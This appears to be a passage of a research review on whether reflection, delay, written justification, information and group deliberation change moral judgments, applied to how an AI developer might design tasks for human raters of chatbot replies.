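|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 2.2 | – | – |
| Take a longer training on biases | 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
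| Take a short training on biases | 2.7 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Justify each answer in writing | 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Earn 20 pence per correct answer | 2.5 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Wait 20 seconds before answering | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Wait 10 seconds before answering | 2.2 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rely on reason, not emotion | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Answer within 10 seconds | 1.6 | −0.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer within 5 seconds | 1.5 | −0.46 | −0.80 |
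| Rely on emotion, not reason | 1.4 | −0.53 | −1.65 |

The training began with three trick questions, such as how many of each animal Moses took on the ark (the ark was Noah's). In the longer version, participants read an explanation of each mistake and wrote four sentences about what they had learned. This was the most effective technique, perhaps partly because both the training and the test consisted of puzzles.

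The forced waits can't have failed because people answered early, since the software accepted no answer until the time was up. People may have read the question, settled on an answer and waited for the button to work. The appeal to reason greatly increased how much people said they had reasoned but didn't improve their scores, so a developer can't find out by asking raters whether they have reflected.

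Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol had earlier tested some of the same techniques on 1,748 people in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (2020), using riddles that depend less on arithmetic. In one, people had to say what place they would be in if they overtook the runner in second place (the answer is second, not first). Compared with no instructions, asking people to justify their answers raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations, debiasing training by 0.52, and the two together by 0.54, so combining them added almost nothing. As before, asking people to wait 20 seconds made no detectable difference.

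Justifying their answers more than tripled the time people spent on the four riddles, from 75 seconds to 250. At that rate, a rater who explained every choice would need about 44 more seconds per choice. The benefit is also uncertain, since the effect in the 2022 experiment was less than half as large.

All of these scores come from problems with a correct answer, so they measure whether people resist a tempting mistake, not whether a moral verdict is more considered. Payment for correct answers can't carry over to contested moral cases, but training might in part. A developer could teach raters to check for facts they tend to miss, such as a user's admission of fault, but could not teach them which reply to prefer without supplying the verdict.

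Written justification needs no answer key, so it is the easiest of the successful techniques to apply to moral cases. But Isler and colleagues warn that when people have to justify their answers about helping others, they may give socially desirable answers, and they recommend training instead for such questions.

### Asking for a fast answer, then a slow one

A researcher can test whether thinking changes a verdict by asking the same person twice. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, did this in four studies of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. In one dilemma, participants decided whether to flood the lower level of a submarine, drowning their brother and three others, to save 12 people on the upper level. Participants first had to answer quickly while memorising a pattern, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They then saw the dilemma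 again and could take as long as they liked.

Few people changed their minds between their first and final answers. *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of lecture slides, calculates from the published figures that about 84% of final refusals to sacrifice anyone followed an initial refusal. About the same share of final acceptances followed an initial acceptance.

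People who answer twice might repeat their first answer just to look consistent. To check this, Bago and De Neys had another group answer only once, without time pressure. That group accepted the sacrifice 85.4% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the final answers in the main study, so giving a fast answer first did not noticeably distort the slow one.

Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys used the same method in seven studies of games with money (*Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*). They too challenge the idea that people need deliberation to correct a selfish or generous first impulse.

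But the slow answers in these experiments may not be especially reflective. When Isler and Yilmaz had people answer reasoning problems quickly and then again slowly, the second answers were better than the first but no better than those of people who answered once at their own pace. The method seems to compare hurried answers with ordinary ones. If moral dilemmas work the same way, a developer who asked raters to confirm each choice would mostly get the same choice again.

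Haste may also change answers without making people more emotional or more principled. The slides describe experiments by Gawronski and colleagues in which a distracting task made people more inclined to do nothing but did not make them care less about the consequences. A person who refuses to flood the submarine's lower level may therefore be avoiding action rather than objecting to the killing.

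### Whether harder thinking changes the verdict

In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported two experiments that seemed to show reflection changing moral judgments. In one, people who first worked on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem became more willing to sacrifice one person for several. In the other, participants read about consensual sex between adult siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had extra time to think.

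Neither result has held up well. FORRT's entry for the 2012 paper, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two failed replications. In one, the puzzles did not make people more willing to accept the sacrifice. A 2022 paper with the same main title reports two repetitions of the sibling experiment, with 347 and 717 Czech students. Participants had either two minutes to reflect on the argument or no time at all. The extra time did not make the strong argument more persuasive in either repetition. In the larger one, the strong argument persuaded slightly more people than the weak one, with or without the two minutes.

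Some philosophers dismiss surveys of ordinary people's intuitions as snap reactions. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested this objection in five experiments. They made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds, promised others double pay for the right answer, told a third group that they would have to explain their answers in detail, and gave a fourth a mathematical puzzle first. The cases were about knowledge and the meaning of names. In one, a woman reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped days ago, and participants say whether she knows the time.

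Kneer and colleagues summarise the results as "Nothing mattered." The one exception was an experiment with 264 people, in which the promise of extra pay made participants more likely to say that the woman knows the time. Most philosophers think she doesn't, so any extra effort took people further from the expert view. The experiments could have missed small effects, and they did not test moral questions.

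These experiments also tested reflection only in the thin sense of attention and effort. Some of the philosophers they respond to mean a richer kind, in which someone questions a person about similar cases and the implications of each answer. A minute's wait involves no such questioning and gives a rater no new information about the user or her partner, so it meets few of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment.

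One prompt does seem to have changed moral verdicts reliably. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) asked some people to think about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas, while others answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. Someone might refuse to harm one person for the sake of several out of respect for a rule, indifference to the several, or reluctance to act. To separate these possibilities, the researchers varied the dilemmas so that a moral rule sometimes forbade an action and sometimes required it, and the benefits sometimes exceeded the harms and sometimes didn't.

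In three experiments, thinking about reasons made people's choices follow moral rules more closely. It had no reproducible effect on how much they weighed consequences or on how willing they were to act. The time people took did not explain the result, so what people think about may matter separately from how long they think.

In the apology case, asking raters for reasons could lead them to prefer the scolding reply. They will easily find a rule that the user broke, such as respect for privacy, but may find it harder to state the kindness of helping her as a rule. Ng and colleagues did not test anything like this.

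### Why accepting a sacrifice is not a sign of reflection

Psychologists call an answer *utilitarian* when someone accepts harming one person to save several. The name comes from the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Early work linked such answers to slow thinking, which makes them a tempting test of whether a prompt has made people reflect.

*Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) sets out the mistake as an argument with two premises: slow thinking gives correct answers, and utilitarian answers come from slow thinking. Both are false as general claims. Slow thinking can introduce errors. For example, people asked whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder can slip while working through the steps, and those who guess from the fact that all the numbers are even can do better on such problems. In the fast-then-slow experiments,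 most people who gave a utilitarian answer gave it immediately.

Greene, whose theory Kahane criticised, accepts in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks they engage separate emotional and rational processes, and cites studies of people with brain damage as the strongest evidence. *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures* (2020) also defends a link between reasoning and utilitarian answers, using eight studies with several kinds of measure.

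People who do well on reasoning tests give somewhat more utilitarian answers, but the wording of the question matters. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, point out that most studies ask whether the sacrifice is acceptable, whereas utilitarianism says one should make it. In earlier research that they review, good reasoners were more likely to say that the sacrifice was permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), but no more likely to say that it was required (−0.03 and −0.13). Good reasoners may therefore be more tolerant of the sacrifice without being more convinced that it is right.

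A developer who selected prompts because they produced utilitarian answers would be selecting for a moral position.

### Reflective people and lenient verdicts

If people often condemn acts without thinking, those who habitually reflect should condemn less, at least where the case for condemnation is weak. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, tested this in two studies with 698 Americans. Participants said whether various acts would be wrong even in a place where people accepted them. Some acts directly harmed someone, such as selling fake concert tickets. Others did not, such as wearing pyjamas to work or an adult brother and sister kissing passionately in private.

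People who did well on three problems of the bat-and-ball type were less likely to treat the harmless acts as wrong everywhere. Royzman and colleagues had predicted no such difference for fraud and theft, and the results supported this prediction. Political views, age, education and sensitivity to gut feelings did not fully account for the pattern.

In two studies with 455 and 428 people, Gouiran and Cova found that better reasoners also judged minor but clear wrongs less harshly. The researchers designed these cases to leave little to think over, so a more careful reading of the facts probably doesn't explain the leniency.

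These correlations compare different people, but snap moralism is defined by one person changing their mind. Good reasoners may have milder first reactions. Gouiran and Cova cite a study in which people with a reflective style were more accepting of harmless violations even under a time limit. They also mention evidence that good reasoners care less about morality in general, which is different from reflecting more. So the correlations don't show that a hasty rater would become gentler after thinking longer.

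### Waits of seconds, minutes and a day

The strongest evidence that waiting can make people less harsh comes from the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, they split it that way, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Refusal is a kind of punishment, because a player who refuses 2 euros out of 10 gives up 2 euros to deny 8 to someone who made an unfair offer.

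In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel made players wait about ten minutes before replying to an offer. The wait raised acceptance of low offers from under 20% to 60–80%. Isler and Yilmaz cite a 2013 experiment by Neo and colleagues in which a 15-minute delay also reduced refusals, and suggest that the players may have become less angry. If so, waits of 10 or 20 seconds are far too short for anger to fade.

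A longer wait doesn't necessarily work better. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz tested a 24-hour delay in a large online experiment published in 2015. The delay reduced refusals when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash.

These players had received the unfair offers themselves and made money by accepting them. Those who calmed down may have accepted because they reflected on fairness, or just because they wanted the 2 euros. Raters aren't wronged in the cases they judge and don't gain money by choosing a particular answer. Most prompts probably don't make raters angry enough to need a cooling-off period, but some might, such as the one from the manager who wants to avoid hiring women.

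A developer could test whether a short delay changes which replies raters choose. Raters would read a prompt, work on other cases for 15 minutes, and then return to choose a reply, so the wait would add little paid time. A control group would need to reread the prompt and choose straight away, because rereading might change answers by itself. Waiting for days is a different test, since raters may forget the case or learn something new, and researchers have used such gaps mainly to measure whether ratings are stable.

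### The objection that reasons come afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that asking for reasons makes people reconsider. In a 2001 paper, he described two siblings, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while on holiday. He argued that readers immediately feel revulsion and know that it is wrong, and only then look for arguments to support what they feel. Royzman and colleagues liken reasoning, as Haidt sees it, to a press secretary who defends decisions without taking part in them. Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008), in *The psychology of moral reasoning*, add that Haidt thinks the purpose of moral reasoning is to influence other people's intuitions. If Haidt is right, a rater's written explanation would be addressed to an audience from the start.

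Giving reasons can distort a preference as well as defend it. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who just tasted them. In a related experiment, published in 1993 by Wilson, Schooler and others, students chose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons chose different kinds of posters and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. They may have chosen whatever was easiest to praise in words. In the apology case, "she violated his privacy" is easy to write, but a sense that the user needs help may be hard to explain.

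Royzman and colleagues found that good reasoners reached different verdicts from other people, which seems to contradict the press-secretary view. If reasoning only defended first reactions, good reasoners should argue better but reach the same verdicts as everyone else. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since good reasoners may have different first reactions, though the difference in verdicts remained after the researchers allowed for how much people said they trusted their gut feelings.

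Another reply is that a person can like a jam for no reason, but someone who condemns an act should be able to say what is wrong with it. If a rater finds that she has no reason to scold the user, she has learned something relevant. A developer should still distinguish a verdict that changes because the original reason was bad from one that changes because the original reason was hard to express.

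How a developer asks raters for reasons may matter more than whether it asks. Raters who choose a reply and then explain it have a verdict to defend. Kneer and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Koriat and colleagues in which people had to list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. Listing the reasons made them less overconfident. In the apology case, a rater would write the best reason for scolding and the best reason for helping before choosing. The experiment used questions with correct answers, so we don't yet know whether this works for moral verdicts.

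### Reflection and disagreement

If reflection brings people closer to their own principles, it may also make them disagree more. *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen, 2023) models a choice as a weighted average of the most profitable option (a_C), the one other people usually choose (a_N) and the one the person thinks is morally right (a_M).

$$a^* = \frac{\alpha\,a_C + \beta\,a_N + \gamma\,a_M}{\alpha + \beta + \gamma}$$

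Thinking about morality raises γ, the weight on the person's own moral view. Suppose two people's moral ideals are 100 points apart and they agree about everything else. If α is 2 and β and γ are both 1, their choices will be 25 points apart. If γ rises to 2, the gap grows to 40 points, although neither person's ideals have changed.

Kurschilgen tested this in a German laboratory, where 320 people made choices about money for themselves and another participant. In one choice, a person could give up 10 tokens to raise the other's income from 120 to 204, which increased the total but also the inequality. In another, the person could give up 10 tokens to cut the other's income from 180 to 96, which reduced both. Before learning whether they would make the decisions, some participants privately stated which option in each choice they found morally right.

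Participants who had stated their opinions beforehand acted less selfishly, giving up an average of 71 tokens, compared with 37 among those who had not. The spread between people who favoured a larger total and people who favoured equality also grew by a third. However, participants who had stated their opinions saw them on screen while making the real choices, so some may have followed them to avoid seeming inconsistent, at least to themselves.

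If raters hold different convictions, their sincere answers will differ, so more disagreement doesn't mean that reflection has failed, though it is awkward for a developer who wants a single standard. A developer who judged prompts by how much raters agreed would reject the ones that revealed these differences. Kurschilgen measured what people did with money, whereas judging a stranger's behaviour costs nothing, so the effect on ratings could be smaller or larger.

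### Simply asking for a considered verdict

The easiest technique is to change the question from "Which reply is better?" to something like "Which reply would you still choose after thinking it over?" Nobody seems to have compared these two questions on moral cases, but some studies have tested similar instructions.

In *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, Capraro, Everett and Earp told people to rely on either reason or emotion, then asked for their moral views. In the first study, with 263 people, those told to use reason were more willing to accept harming an innocent person for the greater good (4.27 against 3.54 on a seven-point scale). The two groups hardly differed on whether people should make large sacrifices to help strangers (4.02 against 4.14).

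This study had no group without instructions, so either the emotion or the reason instructions could have produced the difference. Results on reasoning problems suggest that it came mainly from the emotion instructions. When Isler and Yilmaz used almost the same instructions, telling people to rely on emotion lowered their scores considerably, while telling them to rely on reason left their scores unchanged. An appeal to reason may add nothing to what people already do when they answer at their own pace.

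A few instructions seem to have changed people's answers to moral questions. Kneer and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Pizarro and colleagues about acts whose intended result comes about in an unintended way. People judged these acts differently when asked for their "most rational, objective judgment." But such an instruction also describes the kind of person who would give the desired answer, so some participants may have been performing by reporting what they thought a rational person would say.

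A request for a considered verdict could have the same problem if it praises reason over feeling, since raters may take "considered" to mean detached or lenient. A developer could avoid some of this by telling raters what to consider instead of how to consider it. In the apology case, the developer might ask raters which reply they would choose after rereading what the user has admitted and imagining what her partner would say.

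## Studies of discussion, information and punishment

Asking a rater to wait or give reasons makes her go over what she already knows. A briefing or a discussion can give her new facts or arguments. Criminologists have tested the effects of briefings and discussions more than most researchers have, because surveys around the world have found for decades that 70–80% of people think courts are too lenient. If these people would ask for less punishment once they knew more about the offenders, their survey answers would be a clear case of snap moralism.

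### Jurors and the people they convicted

In 2005 the chief justice of Australia's highest court suggested asking jurors about sentences, since they know a case far better than people who answer a survey. *Public judgement on sentencing* (Warner, Davis and colleagues, 2011) reports a study that did this in Tasmania with 698 jurors from 138 trials. After convicting the defendant, the jurors stayed in court to hear the arguments about the sentence. Before the judge announced it, each juror chose a sentence from a list. Their choices were more lenient than the judge's in 52% of cases and harsher in 44%.

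Yet these jurors were as unhappy with the courts in general as everyone else. In the same questionnaire, 76% said that sentences for violent crimes were too lenient, and 80% said so about sex offences. The researchers then sent them the judge's reasons and a booklet about crime and sentencing, and 445 jurors returned a second questionnaire. By that stage, 90% called the sentence in their own case very or fairly appropriate, but many still complained about sentences in general:

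| Type of offence | Sentences in general are too lenient | Own case deserved a harsher sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 66% | 35% |
| Sex offences | 70% | 46% |
| Property | 46% | 28% |
| Drugs | 49% | 46% |

The first column includes jurors from every kind of trial, but differences in the trials they saw don't fully explain the gap. Among jurors who had tried a violent offender, 62% still thought that sentences for violence were generally too lenient.

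So the jurors kept their harsh general opinion after reflection, alongside a milder opinion about the one offender they had seen. People asked the general question probably imagine a worse offender than the courts usually deal with. In the first questionnaire, 41% of jurors thought that more than half of all crime involves violence, when the real share is a quarter or less. Jurors who overestimated the share were more punitive. Similarly, a developer who asks whether chatbots should help people who snoop on their partners may get a harsh answer from raters who would gladly help the user in the apology case.

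The judge's authority may explain part of the 90% approval, because jurors knew the sentence when they rated it. It can't explain their earlier leniency, because they made those choices before the judge spoke. Information can evidently make verdicts harsher too, since learning the judge's decision moved lenient jurors more than harsh ones. Of the jurors who had first chosen a harsher sentence than the judge, 57% still wanted a harsher one afterwards, but only 18% of those who had first chosen a more lenient sentence still wanted a more lenient one.

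Only 36% of eligible jurors responded, and the rate ranged from 59% in one city to 14% in another. The study also had no comparison group that judged the same cases from a short summary, so it can't show how much a trial changes anyone's mind.

### A weekend in Manchester

A *deliberative poll* measures what a representative sample of the public thinks before and after its members learn about an issue and discuss it. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one, held in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people across Britain about crime, and 301 of them accepted an invitation to spend a weekend discussing it. Participants received a booklet with arguments for and against the main proposals. In Manchester they talked in randomly assigned groups of ten to twenty, each with a trained moderator, and questioned experts and politicians. Before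 leaving, they filled in the original questionnaire again.

Of 16 questions about punishment, 12 showed a statistically significant change, always in the less punitive direction. These are some of the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour):

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
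| Give every murderer a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

Participants had become more lenient, but they still wanted tough sentences. Hough and Park (2002) also analysed the event in *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?* and likewise found less punitive answers on many measures but not all. Some of the change concerned whether punishment works more than whether offenders deserve it. The share who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%, according to The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions*.

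Participants learned relevant facts. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. Participants who knew more at the end had also changed their views more. Luskin and colleagues combined most of the punishment questions into a scale from 0 to 100. They estimated that a participant who started at her group's average and got none of seven factual questions right would have become about 1 point less punitive, and one who got all seven right about 9 points. This fits the idea that facts changed people's minds, but participants who paid more attention would have taken in more of the arguments as well as more of the facts.

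The poll had no randomly assigned control group, so it is hard to tell why individuals changed their answers. The average answer about the death penalty hardly changed, yet 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time. Some had presumably reconsidered, while others may never have had a settled view. The organisers filmed the weekend for television, so participants had a large audience for their discussions, though not for their questionnaires.

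### Whether milder views last

Indermaur, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *A matter of judgement*, ran a stronger test in Australia. They randomly assigned people either to receive information and deliberate or to a control group. They then measured three general attitudes: punitiveness, confidence in the courts and acceptance of alternatives to prison. All three changed significantly straight after the sessions, but nine months later the changes had gone and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

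Indermaur and colleagues attribute the immediate change to a shift in how people related to the task, not to the sessions having briefly educated them. They recommend paying more attention to how officials involve the public than to what the public knows. Someone who has just worked through sentencing may answer as if she were responsible for the result, then months later answer as a member of the public again. Participants may also have wanted to please the organisers, and a control group that had no session can't rule this out.

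A developer doesn't necessarily need the change to last, because a rating only has to reflect careful thought on the day the rater gives it. But the fading makes repeated questions harder to interpret as a test of reflection. A rater who switches back to the scolding reply after nine months may have found the milder choice unconvincing or forgotten why she made it. Giving her the same information again before asking would help distinguish these explanations.

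On other subjects, some effects of deliberation have lasted longer. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* reports that opinions changed in two of five policy areas after a six-day event on energy and climate, and that the changes lasted for six months. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* followed more than 500 American voters after a weekend of discussion and found differences in voting between them and a control group a year later. The paper attributes these differences to greater political engagement, which is different from a lasting change in what people think is right.

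### When talk makes verdicts harsher

Jurors in the United States sometimes award *punitive damages*, money that a defendant must pay as punishment on top of compensation for the harm. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied how discussion affects these awards, with more than 3,000 participants eligible for jury service. Each person first judged a case privately. Groups of six then discussed it and had to agree on a verdict.

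The mock juries usually awarded more than the median amount their members had favoured before discussion, a pattern Sunstein and colleagues call a *severity shift*. In 27% of the juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had privately chosen. Discussion also made the awards more erratic, even though each came from six people rather than one.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the shift to a *rhetorical asymmetry*: arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants a large award can say that a rich company won't notice a small one, or that other companies need a warning. A juror who wants a smaller award has to defend a limit without seeming to excuse what the company did. So when jurors start with different figures, discussion tends to raise them. Concern for appearances could add to this, since jurors don't want to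 seem to side with the defendant.

Other mock juries rated how severe the punishment should be on a fixed scale instead of naming a sum. Discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. This pattern fits *group polarization*, the tendency of groups to move further in the direction their members already lean. A general advantage for harsh arguments would not have lowered the low ratings. In a group that mostly favours severity, people hear more arguments for it, and those who want to fit in have a reason to favour it too.

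The Manchester poll did not follow this pattern. Its participants began on the punitive side, so polarization should have made them harsher, but the average on the combined punishment scale became more punitive in only 2 of the 20 groups. In 15 groups, members' views on punishment ended up further apart than they had started, which would be odd if members were simply conforming.

Several differences could explain the contrast. The Manchester groups had moderators and balanced outside information, and their members did not have to agree. The mock juries had to agree on a single verdict and heard nothing beyond the case and each other's arguments. They also punished defendants in particular lawsuits, while people in Manchester judged policies. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so we can't say which of them explains the contrast.

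### Moral dilemmas in groups

Discussion doesn't push all moral verdicts in one direction either. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked two live crowds, of 3,288 and 582 people, to rate four controversial acts, including an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. The scale ran from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and participants also said how confident they were. They then discussed each act in groups of three for up to two minutes, tried to agree on a rating, and finally gave revised individual ratings.

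The average of the three individual ratings became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and less extreme in 42.5%. The moves towards the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points against 1.11 for moves towards the extremes. Groups agreed more often when one member held a middling view with high confidence. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays", and they seem to have acted as mediators. In groups that agreed, the initial rating of the person at each extreme affected the final rating of the person at the other. This did not happen in groups that failed to agree, or in a control experiment where 98 people revised their ratings without talking.

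The person in the middle of a group can hold an extreme view. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3 but the middle person is at 9, so the group becomes more extreme if it settles near her view. Whether discussion moderates a group of raters may therefore depend on who is in it.

Agreement can also be superficial. In an experiment by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, groups of four or five judged moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. According to the highlights in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), the groups accepted harm for the greater good more often than individuals did. They were also less stressed after answering, perhaps because sharing a decision to harm someone makes it less upsetting. But the discussion did not change people's private judgments, so a developer that recorded only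 the group verdicts would train its model on opinions that members didn't necessarily hold.

Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two studies that used the same sequence of private, group and private judgments but got a different result. Participants rated both options in ten dilemmas, saying how acceptable each was and how far it was morally required. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had, a compromise that people on both sides could accept. Groups also moved towards the majority view, but not towards the greater good. This time the later private judgments changed too.

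Other findings also conflict. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* separates the possible reasons for a utilitarian answer and concludes that groups pay more attention to consequences than individuals do, without caring less about moral rules. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis describes a study in which a short discussion about sharing out limited resources made the results less utilitarian and better for the people who had least. A developer therefore can't correct for group discussion by adjusting the ratings in a known direction.

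### Telling the ingredients apart

People who discuss a case usually also get more facts, arguments from the other side, extra time and sometimes a moderator. Afterwards, they may answer privately or as a group. Most of these studies changed several of these things at once. Even a randomized experiment, such as the one by Indermaur and colleagues, can't separate the effect of information from that of deliberation if everyone in the treatment group got both.

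Facts seem to have a modest effect on general opinions. Among Tasmanian jurors who completed both questionnaires, the share who thought sentences for violent crimes were too lenient fell from 73% to 66% after they received the booklet and the judge's reasons. But the information did not reach everyone. Only 62% read the whole booklet, and 38% of those who returned the second questionnaire still thought that crime had risen. A developer could require raters to open the full conversation before judging a reply, so that they have at least seen the facts.

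**Hearing the other side** may help people imagine a position they had not considered. In Manchester, experts who defended the rights of suspects asked participants to picture themselves as wrongly accused. Support for the right to remain silent under police questioning then rose from 2.81 to 3.19 on the five-point scale. Participants also learned how the courts work during the same weekend, so we can't attribute the change to the exercise alone.

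The effects of time and discussion are easier to separate. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) asked 119 Japanese students whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway train, killing one person but saving five. The students answered within five seconds, again with no time limit, and a third time after about five minutes of discussion in groups of three or four. The share who would pull the lever fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%.

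But the steps always came in that order, so the fall after the discussion could partly reflect being asked a third time. Between the first two answers, students also rated ten statements about the dilemma, such as whether they would regret sacrificing someone. Rating these may have changed their minds more than the extra time did. By the end, students were more reluctant to take responsibility for a death, and the more reluctant ones were less likely to pull the lever. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that fear of a bad reputation contributes to this reluctance. If so, students may have been influenced by having an audience during the discussion as well as by the arguments they heard.

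None of these studies compared groups with and without a **moderator**. A **private final answer** is the best understood component, because researchers can ask the same people for a group verdict and a private one, then compare them. When the two differ, as they did in Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami's study, at least some people agreed with the group only in public.

To separate the rest, a developer could randomly assign raters to four conditions for the apology case:

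1. Raters read a one-line summary of the user's request before choosing a reply.
2. They read the full conversation.
3. They read the full conversation and the best written argument for each reply.
4. They read all of this and discuss it in a group.

Everyone would spend the same amount of time and choose privately at the end. Each condition would add one element to the previous condition, so comparing successive conditions would show that element's effect. A further condition could test the effect of having a moderator.

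Such an experiment would need about 390 raters in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2) between them. Raters who talk to each other influence each other, so their answers provide less information than the same number of independent answers. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, the discussion condition would need about 550 raters to be as informative as 390 working alone.

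### Keeping the audience out of a discussion

A rater who works alone may worry only about a reviewer, but in a discussion she also has to defend her choice in front of her peers. She soon learns which opinions they favor and can easily conform.

Collecting answers privately before and after the discussion reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Luskin and colleagues estimated that if a Manchester participant's fellow group members began 10 points more punitive on the 100-point scale, she ended up nearly 3 points more punitive than she otherwise would have. The estimate is imprecise, and it doesn't separate the effect of conformity from that of hearing more arguments on one side. But it suggests that a group's composition can affect even the answers its members give privately.

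Organisers can reduce the remaining pressure by mixing people with different views and not asking them to agree. Choosing strangers probably also helps, since people have less to lose by disagreeing with someone they won't meet again. Some of the groups in Hashimoto and colleagues' experiment included friends.

Raters could also exchange anonymous written arguments. Forecasters have long used a similar process, the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer privately, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For moral ratings, showing only the reasons would be safer, because a summary of the answers would reveal the majority view.

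In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI system that mediates written exchanges of opinion. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group privately wrote their opinions on a question of British public policy. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system then wrote a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

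People using such a system don't have to speak up in front of the others, so they have much less of an audience. However, the system is designed to produce a statement that people will endorse, and they may endorse one because it is vague enough to suit everybody. For rating work, a developer could have the system give each rater the strongest objection to their choice instead of looking for common ground. The developer would then have to check that the system presented both sides equally well, or the model's biases could influence the ratings used to train later models.

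Replacing the human group with AI models would not avoid the problems of group judgment. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that language models accept more harm for the greater good when they judge as a group, as people did in Keshmirian's earlier experiment. A developer working with a human group can at least ask each member afterwards what she really thinks.

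## Comparisons of first-person and third-person questions, and of words with deeds

A developer can also change only the question, without giving the rater new facts or involving other people. In the apology case, the developer asks the rater what she herself would do, want or accept, instead of whether the user deserves a scolding. The developer hopes that someone who condemns strangers easily will take more care when she imagines being in their place.

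### Whose place the rater imagines

Researchers use "first-person framing" for several kinds of question. In the apology case, the rater could imagine being:

- **The person who acts:** "Suppose you suspected your partner of lying. Would you read his messages?"
- **The person affected or judged:** "Suppose your partner had read your messages", or "Suppose a friend found out that you had read your partner's. What could the friend fairly say to you?"
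- **The user who receives the reply:** "Suppose you had read your partner's messages and asked a chatbot to help you apologise. Which reply would you want?"

A rater might say that she would never snoop on her partner, that she would be furious if her partner snooped on her, and that she would want help apologizing if she ever did it herself. These opinions are consistent, so her answer to one question is a poor guide to the others. The third question, about the reply she would want to receive, is closest to what a developer wants to know, but psychologists have mostly studied people who imagine acting or being hurt by someone else's actions.

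### "You" instead of "John"

The simplest experiments change only who acts in the scenario. For *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (2008), Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz asked students about a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. According to Schwitzgebel's *Second-Person vs. Third-Person Presentations of Moral Dilemmas* (2013), 65% of 43 students said it was permissible to divert the train when the person at the switch was "you", and 90% of 42 students said so when it was "John". The students were therefore stricter with themselves than with a stranger, which would be surprising if first-person questions simply made people lenient. But with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 42 percentage points.

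Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, found a similar difference among 40 students using another case, in which a captain will spare a group of captives if a visitor shoots one of them. Only 19% said that "you" would be morally obliged to shoot, while 53% said that "Jim" would be. Professional philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim", and they also reversed the students' pattern in the train case. Tobia and colleagues argue that the wording should make no difference, since hardly any moral theory permits you to do something that it forbids others to do.

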